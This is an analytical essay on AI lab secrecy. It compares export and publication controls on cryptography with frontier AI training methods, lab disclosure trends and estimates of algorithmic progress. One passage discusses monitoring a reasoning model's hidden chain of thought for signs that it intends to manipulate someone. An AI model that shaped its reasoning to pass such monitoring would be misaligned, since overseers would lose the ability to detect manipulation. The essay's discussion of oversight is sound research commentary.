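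Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, finds that private inventors still get almost no warning of a secrecy order. The list of topics that trigger a review is itself secret, and the last version the public can read, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Patent law lets an inventor publish an idea and apply for a patent within the following year, and changes in 2013 widened this exception. A secrecy order may therefore come after the invention is public. Nestor also doubts that the orders are constitutional, but inventors have rarely challenged them in court.

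### Inman's proposal and voluntary review

Inman had practical reasons for concern. If foreign governments adopted the new techniques, the NSA might lose the ability to read their messages. They could also use open research to find weaknesses in their existing codes or to attack American ones. Replacing codes took a long time. In the early 1980s the United States still used some encryption equipment from soon after the Second World War, and was designing systems to last until 2030.

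When Inman visited researchers in California, they told him that businesses would soon need encryption to protect their computers and that the government would not provide it. He had assumed the only buyers outside government were drug dealers. He understood the researchers' argument but remained worried about sales abroad. An internal NSA panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which would have treated cryptography somewhat like nuclear data, as "born secret". The NSA's own history called the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was concerned about academic freedom.

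That left voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but neither authors nor publishers had to follow its advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could clearly separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.

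By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA objected to two, and in both cases everyone accepted the solution. Wallerstein reports that the agency still worried that an author might publish a "blockbuster" paper before officials could react. The system lasted about a decade and then, as Inman later recalled, "fell apart" because civilian uses of cryptography had multiplied so much.

Inman wanted to extend the approach to other fields, including computer hardware and software, lasers and manufacturing processes. In January 1982, as deputy director of the CIA, he proposed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science that peer review should consider possible harm to the country, both before research started and before publication. He warned scientists that Congress might impose stricter rules if they refused. Under his proposal, reviewers would have to recognise dangerous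 work in advance, which even the NSA had failed to do. The agency had approved the government grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA because, according to its internal history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

Research grants gave the government more influence. The National Science Foundation (NSF) let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but made the final funding decisions. When the NSF funded Adleman in 1980, it required him to report results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones.

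### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

By then the government was worried about Soviet access to American science in general. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union had gained substantially from American technology but that very little of the resulting harm came from universities and open research. The panel favored protecting the country by staying ahead in science rather than by hiding results. It recommended that most university research be entirely open and that the government classify the small part that clearly needed secrecy.

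The panel allowed for a narrow grey area between the two, where the government could add limited conditions to research contracts. Research would fall into this area only if it met four tests:

- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
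- The United States was the only source of the information, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Many AI methods could pass the first three tests, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is the hardest to pass, because a method does not have a single source if researchers elsewhere can discover it independently.

President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, college or laboratory, the government should classify it. Otherwise, the research should remain unrestricted unless a statute requires restrictions.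 The rule was meant to prevent officials from imposing informal secrecy on research they had not been willing to classify.

Condoleezza Rice, as national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive was still policy, and in 2010 the Defense Department instructed its agencies to follow it. No president is known to have withdrawn it, but it is a presidential policy rather than a statute, so a president could replace it without Congress. It also offers little protection to frontier AI companies, because their unpublished training methods are proprietary research, which the directive excludes, and because they mostly pay for the work themselves.

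### Source code as speech

The dispute over publication reached the courts in the 1990s. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. Meanwhile, President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's export regulations. These still required a licence to put encryption source code on the internet, but not to print it in a book.

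In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. Requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. The majority found that the rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review. It limited its decision to encryption source code rather than extending it to all software. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a means of controlling a machine.

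The ruling lost its force as precedent in September 1999, when the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and, as is usual, withdrew the earlier opinion. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the larger panel had reached a decision, and the court sent the case back to the district court. The district judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

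The 2000 rules let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it.

These cases suggest that a researcher who wants to publish code for an AI training method would have a serious free-speech claim. Model weights are a harder case, since they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn ideas. The First Amendment matters less if the company that owns a method wants to keep it secret.

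### What the controls achieved

The case that the export controls worked rests on their effect on products, since most people use the encryption that comes with their software. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, while customers at home could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

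The NSA had also influenced the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s and banks used widely. The agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That made trying every key 256 times easier than with a 64-bit key. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had weakened the standard. Corrigan-Gibbs calls this denial misleading at best in light of declassified records. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

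Strong encryption reached ordinary products late, though perhaps not only because of the controls. Inman later said the new techniques spread much more slowly than he had expected, because there was little demand for them outside governments. Less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had feared, even though good systems were available.

Critics reply that the controls failed to contain the ideas and left civilians with weaker protection. Researchers around the world could read about RSA from 1977, and foreign companies could build products with it. In 2015, long after the rules changed, security researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use weak export-grade keys from the 1990s. Inman changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect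 companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak civilian security could do.

Both accounts are largely right, because they concern different controls. Restrictions on publication failed almost at once, while restrictions on products and standards had effects for more than 20 years. Those lasting effects are less encouraging for AI secrecy than they may seem, because they depended on what most people used. The NSA could still read a great deal of traffic as long as most people used weak products, even if experts knew how to build better ones. A rival developing AI needs only one team that knows the secret method, so slow adoption by everyone else gives no protection.

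### How AI algorithms differ

An AI training method resembles a cipher in that researchers can often describe it briefly, it has both civilian and military uses, and people without government clearances or funding can discover it. But voluntary review suited cryptography partly because the field was small and the NSA was expert enough to judge its papers. In 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein left open whether the system could work in other fields, but said any attempt would have to account for how they differed from cryptography. AI research is far larger, so a government would struggle to review it in the same way. Reviewing the unpublished work of a few frontier companies would be more manageable, if officials had enough expertise.

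Cryptographers also have another reason to publish, which AI developers only partly share. Since the 19th century they have tried to design systems that remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that AI developers should learn from this tradition, because outside scrutiny finds flaws that secrecy leaves in place. The argument is strong for safety measures, which outsiders can test and help repair, but weaker for methods that make training cheaper, because publishing them gives competitors the same savings.

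The largest difference between frontier AI and cryptography is that a frontier training method is of limited use without large numbers of advanced chips, which a cipher doesn't need. The need for computing power also makes independent discovery harder, because some methods show their value only in large experiments. This should help AI methods stay secret longer than public-key cryptography did, at least from university researchers and small companies. It offers much less protection against large foreign companies and governments, which are the most likely to have the chips and are the rivals that advocates of state secrecy worry about most.

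## How AI laboratories stopped publishing their methods, 2019 to 2026

Frontier AI companies began to hold back their papers without any known government order, whereas the NSA spent years trying to get cryptographers to hold back theirs. This largely supports the premise that the most important future algorithms will be unpublished. But the companies' reasons were mainly commercial, so they may not keep their secrets as long or as carefully as a government would like.

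The field had been unusually open. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and any competitor could build on it. Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he chose the company's name because he wanted it to publish all its research.

### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but also withheld the training data and training code.

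OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. The company was therefore mainly withholding a finished product, and a competent team with enough compute could build its own. OpenAI acknowledged this, and hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks. It also wrote that nobody could control research in this area without slowing AI as a whole, because the innovations behind GPT-2 were central to the field. Anyone drafting a law to classify AI methods would face the same difficulty.

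OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. Some other groups were similarly cautious. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, held back a large model based on GPT-2. Others thought the delay pointless. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily build one too. DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model.

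OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version about half the size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, since OpenAI could not know of every threat. The replications show that withholding weights gives only brief protection if the method is public and the model is cheap to train.

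### GPT-4, o1 and competition

In March 2023, OpenAI let customers use GPT-4 but disclosed little about how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share more with outsiders who could advise on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

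One part of the report shows how a company can publish a result without revealing the method. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. A graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much OpenAI used.

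Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company kept GPT-4's design secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". In an interview with The Verge, which downes.ca quotes, he called both the competitive and safety reasons self-evident and said OpenAI had been wrong to favour open-sourcing such powerful technology. The safety reason differed from the one OpenAI had given for GPT-2. People could already use GPT-4, so hiding its design could reduce misuse only by making it harder for others to build similar models with weaker safeguards.

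In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, it averaged 74 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but did not disclose the details of the training algorithm.

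OpenAI also hid the text of o1's reasoning, its "chain of thought", and showed users a summary written by the model. It cited the user's experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model. OpenAI argued that developers might read the raw reasoning for signs that a model intends to manipulate someone, but that this works only if the text reflects how the model actually reaches its answers. The company therefore did not want to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so the raw text might contain things it would not want users to see.

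The software developer Simon Willison objected to OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on that reasoning, a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. If he was right, OpenAI was hiding the reasoning to protect the work behind it. But OpenAI had already told competitors in its announcement that the general approach worked, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a way to train a comparable model.

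### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind also became much more reluctant to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported stricter publication rules there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now.

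A six-month delay in publication can be valuable. At the rate RAND cites, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, so in six months it falls by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7. A rival who had to wait for all of that progress would need about 1.7 times as many chips in the meantime. One company's papers contain only part of that progress, so the embargo gives a smaller advantage.

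Some of the reported restrictions protected Google's reputation more than its methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that the company held back work showing its own models performing worse than others and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These claims come from current and former staff, not from a published policy. If true, they support the worry that secrecy meant to protect valuable techniques can also hide information the public needs.

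Meta moved away from openness later. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, defended the company's open-weight Llama models, which anyone could download. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because foreign spies could steal them anyway, and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He also noted that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because much more capable AI would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark as the successor to Llama 4 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark*) and kept its weights private. It still released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

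In these documents, the companies give the risk of misuse, commercial competition, or both as their reasons for withholding. No company cites rivalry between states as a reason for secrecy, and Zuckerberg uses it to argue for openness in his 2024 essay. A company may still care about national security without mentioning it in an announcement. But commercial competition was enough to make companies hide their methods. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that selling access could speed up a competitor's research, so competition may also lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use.

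To an advocate of state secrecy, this makes the government's task easier, because officials would not have to silence a whole research community, as the NSA once hoped to do. They could help a few companies protect what those companies already want to hide. But the interests of the companies and the government only partly overlap. A company may profit from revealing a method that officials would rather keep secret, for example because doing so helps it recruit researchers. It may also hide a method that officials would like American competitors and universities to use.

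### When openness makes AI safer

Before these changes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a developer could share some of these and withhold others. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, since more people could use and improve new methods.

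Bostrom worried that, in the long run, sharing code and science, and possibly information about capabilities, would narrow the gaps between the leading developers. A developer that is a year ahead and needs six months to make its next system safe can do that work and still be first. If publication has cut its lead to three months, it must choose between making the system safe and being first. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was more likely to help in both the short and the long run, because rivals can adopt the techniques and outsiders can judge whether the goals are acceptable.

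In his analysis, openness about science also has long-run benefits, because it lets more people work on safety and may stop one group from gaining a dominant position. The balance of benefits and risks depends partly on whose welfare counts. Faster progress helps people alive now, while people who give great weight to future generations may accept a delay in exchange for lower risk. His argument for secrecy also assumes that the leader would spend its extra time on safety, but a company that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons can use its lead to build a more capable model instead.

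Bostrom was concerned with the race between developers. Shevlane and Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, asked more narrowly whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse AI or to help others defend against misuse. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. It helps them most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves.

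How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily people can adopt it. Software flaws are a favourable case, because programmers can often fix one within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Nuclear weapons are an unfavourable case, because publishing centrifuge designs for enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter.

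Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research, because misuse of AI is often harder to defend against. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. That attack exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

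They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They argued that a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to make. Joliot used a version of that excuse in 1939, when he doubted that other laboratories would keep to Szilard's pact. The advice is sound if the profession can coordinate. Otherwise, when one laboratory withholds a result, another may publish it and take the credit.

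Their framework covers deliberate misuse but not military instability or the general benefits of science, so it cannot settle whether a government should classify training methods. It does suggest that, even against a single foreign laboratory, secrecy is more valuable for insights the laboratory could apply but would not soon have found itself.

### The case for open research

Hall and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from computer security. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but warn that people who rely on concealment tend to feel safer than they are. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and publishing it lets other designers learn from it. They do not ask for immediate disclosure of everything. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and the public once there has been time for a repair.

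The two views are partly compatible, because developers can often fix flaws in their own products, while Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts apply to harms outside the product, such as telephone fraud.

Companies still publish a lot of safety research. For example, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* discusses a limitation that makes it easier to oversee AI agents by reading their reasoning. This roughly matches Bostrom's distinction and OpenAI's prediction in its 2018 charter that it would publish less traditional research but that sharing safety research would become more important.

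Laboratories can also publish what a model discovers without explaining how the model works. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but did not publish the methods behind the model. Many of the manuscripts came with formal proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians can use those results without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. AI researchers learn much less from them, apart from the fact that such a model is possible.

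Some mathematicians worry that AI will make their field more secretive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Terence Tao observes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas, which he thinks would seriously damage mathematics in the long term. They would withhold ideas because others could exploit them too quickly, rather than for national security or profit.

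### How much companies still disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by American university researchers, is the most systematic measure of disclosure by AI developers. It scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, how the models perform and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when 14 developers supplied reports and scores improved in every area (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). It fell to about 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

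The fall in scores overstates how much companies changed, because for 2025 the researchers revised the questions, added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The clearest evidence that companies became more secretive is that some stopped disclosing specific facts. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs revealed that it had used about 6 × 10²³ calculations to train its model, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

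The index is also only an indirect measure of algorithmic secrecy. Of its 34 indicators on how companies build models, 29 concern data and compute, so a company could score well on them and still hide its best training method. But training data and compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about. Without that information, outsiders struggle to tell how much of a model's improvement comes from better algorithms and how much from more resources. This makes the leadership premise harder to judge, because the evidence for it depends on separating the two.

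A model's weights do not reveal the text it was trained on or the experiments that failed during its development, so a developer can release the weights and still keep this information secret. Among developers of open models, Wan and colleagues gave IBM and AI21 Labs an average transparency score of 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of only 30.

DeepSeek nevertheless publishes engineering details that American frontier companies would probably keep to themselves. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each piece of text, and reports the chip time used to train it. The report also explains one way to keep the model's router from sending too much text to a few experts. During training, the system slightly lowers the score of any expert that is receiving too much text and raises the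 scores of those receiving too little.

An American law could not make that technique secret again. American companies can use the methods in DeepSeek's papers without revealing anything in return, so each has a commercial reason to withhold its own methods, even if all of them would benefit from publishing more openly. If Chinese developers keep publishing, American secrecy can protect only the methods that Chinese developers have not yet found.

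## Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for guarding algorithms like weapons secrets

American AI companies withhold their methods mainly to stay ahead of one another. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the companies also had to keep these methods from the Chinese state and had hardly begun to do so. He wanted the most important training methods protected the way the United States protects the blueprints of its B-21 bomber.

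Aschenbrenner thought the matter was urgent because he found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Companies could then run huge numbers of these models at once and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. That would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which he expected to decide military competition between states. A lead of a year or two would then be worth almost any sacrifice to protect, and a rival could wipe it out by stealing a file or a few ideas.

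### Why he put algorithms ahead of weights

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, but thought the secrets more urgent. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have gained little without the methods used to create them. The most important weights would be those of a model that could automate AI research. Nobody had trained that model yet, but researchers were already developing the methods to build it. If those methods leaked in 2024 or 2025, guarding the finished model in 2027 would come too late to preserve the lead.

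Aschenbrenner expected the next methods to matter more than earlier ones because of what he called the "data wall". Language models had improved largely by training on more text from the internet, and that text was running out. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read, while a large public archive of the web contained only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Companies were trying to get around the shortage with synthetic data, which models write themselves, and with reinforcement learning. He pointed to AlphaGo, which first imitated expert Go games, then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. A company that found the equivalent for language models could keep improving, while a rival without it would be stuck even if it had plenty of chips.

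Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times a rival's compute. He estimated that algorithms became about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) more efficient each year. At that rate, a 10- to 100-fold advantage corresponds to a lead of two to four years, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for techniques that get more out of a model after its main training, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools, so a shorter lead would be enough. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories.

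Aschenbrenner's argument depends on ideas no longer spreading through published papers. He wrote that AI companies had published everything until a couple of years earlier, which had let newcomers and open-weight models keep up. The leading companies had since stopped, and universities contributed surprisingly little at the frontier. He expected the methods of different companies and countries to diverge, and open models to have a much harder time keeping up. Leaks would then be China's most likely way to stay competitive.

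### What spies could do, and the security he asked for

Aschenbrenner thought AI researchers badly underestimated intelligence agencies. According to him, states had hacked iPhones using only a phone number, modified Google's source code, infiltrated a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and copied 22 million US security-clearance files. These cases show what a determined agency can do, though none involved the theft of AI methods.

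Stealing an algorithmic secret might not require such skill. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and that companies did almost no background checks, stored information on easily hacked commercial services and let staff talk about their work at parties. A foreign company could also hire someone who knew the secrets. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone on a Google paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. Much of this is personal observation or hearsay and is harder to check than his figures, although the Linwei Ding case at Google shows that insiders do steal.

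He nevertheless believed that companies could protect their methods. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. The company could vet and monitor those few and keep the details from everyone else. He cited trading firms that use mathematical models to bet on markets. People had told him that an employee could destroy such a firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets. The comparison makes AI secrets look somewhat easier to keep than they are, because trading firms don't sell the public access to their models. Anyone can question a commercial AI model, and rivals can train on its answers.

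In his view, companies could handle ordinary industrial espionage alone, but would need the government's help against an all-out Chinese effort. He asked for:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base, including those that run models for users;
- research offices built like the sealed rooms where officials handle classified information;
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave for another job;
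- a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs;
- strict limits on outside software, encryption built into the hardware, and close inspection of hardware suppliers;
- continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

Aschenbrenner argued that only a government has the authority to vet employees this closely and threaten them with prison for leaks. But under Executive Order 13526, an official cannot simply classify a method that a private company developed with its own money. He forecast a government-run project by 2027 or 2028, which would remove that obstacle because the government would then own or control the research.

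Such measures would slow research down. He answered that a company falls behind its competitors if it alone accepts a 10 per cent slowdown, but that the country gains if all of them do. American research at 90 per cent of its speed would still give the country an advantage, while research at full speed would give it none if China stole everything. That choice is too stark, because lax security doesn't leak everything and Chinese researchers could make the same discoveries however strict the security was. The 10 per cent figure is also an illustration rather than a measurement, and rules that kept foreign researchers out of sensitive meetings could slow research more.

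### Effective compute and the eight-month halving

The claim that secrets are worth 10 or 100 times the compute depends on effective compute, E = A × C, where C is the physical compute used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms compared with those of some earlier date. A lab that doubles A gets the same benefit as one that doubles its compute, so the value of a secret can be stated as a number of chips.

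For language models, Aschenbrenner took his rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts. Each result gave a model's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text. They began with a known formula for the loss:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, L₀ is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors then let each weight and each piece of text count for more in later years, as if better algorithms had made the model and its training data larger. They took the growth needed to fit the results as the rate of algorithmic progress. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version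 dropped L₀, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. With it, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

RAND cites this halving time, rounded to eight months, which amounts to an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Two years contain three halvings, so a rival that missed two years of progress would need 2³ = 8 times the compute to match the leader. Across the confidence interval, that factor ranges from about 3 to 40. At the central rate, the leader would have to withhold about 27 months of progress to gain a tenfold advantage and nearly four and a half years for a hundredfold one.

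This calculation assumes that all the progress stays secret. If rivals read about or discover half of the three halvings, the rest is worth 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the compute. If they get two of the three, the rest is worth only twice the compute.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone gave the same benefit as about seven times more compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of average progress. If Google had kept the transformer secret and nobody else had found it, the advantage could have been almost as large as the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range. This supports his view that one insight can matter a great deal, but most insights bring much smaller gains.

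Aschenbrenner also said that algorithms were probably about as important as compute. The 2024 study gives them a smaller role, attributing 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and datasets. But it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later steps such as training a model to reason, which he expected to bring large gains.

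### Why later estimates disagree

Later estimates run from about 2 to 60 times a year, partly because researchers have measured different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of ability instead of text prediction. The authors, from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then described a model's score as

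score = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mostly because the value of k is uncertain. That value came from three families of Meta's Llama models. The family with the lowest k implied a gain of 20 times a year, and the one with the highest implied 4 times. A second calculation followed the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they had the highest scores, and gave about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

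The highest estimates are for what Aaron Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once some model has reached it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised in December 2025, he fitted a line for each capability level through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new low in training compute. The median line showed a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average showed a fall of nearly 60-fold.

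Readers who commented on the post doubted the method, because individual levels gave rates from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. One suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had driven the result by using far more compute than they needed. Scher recalculated without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16, and the critic withdrew that point. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress, and that objection still stands. Scher forecast a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

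Rapid catch-up by followers is weak evidence that a leader's secrets are valuable. Followers know that a result is possible and can train their own models on the output of the leader's model, both of which make catching up cheaper even if the leader's methods stay secret. If matching last year's best performance costs 16 times less this year, that counts against the premise that secrecy can contain a capability for long.

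Better data also accounts for some of the measured progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gap. Over that period, developers had also learned to filter their training text and generate synthetic data for the tasks they cared about, and companies were spending billions of dollars on data. A rival that steals the method for making such data gains an algorithmic insight but must still produce the data.

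In that article, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study now guesses that the total rate is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He also concedes that the earlier work assumed all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time, which he calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic he cites, says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The flawed assumption matters especially for the debate about secrecy, because the value of a secret depends on how far apart the laboratories' algorithms are.

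Company insiders should know more, but they have published little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year.

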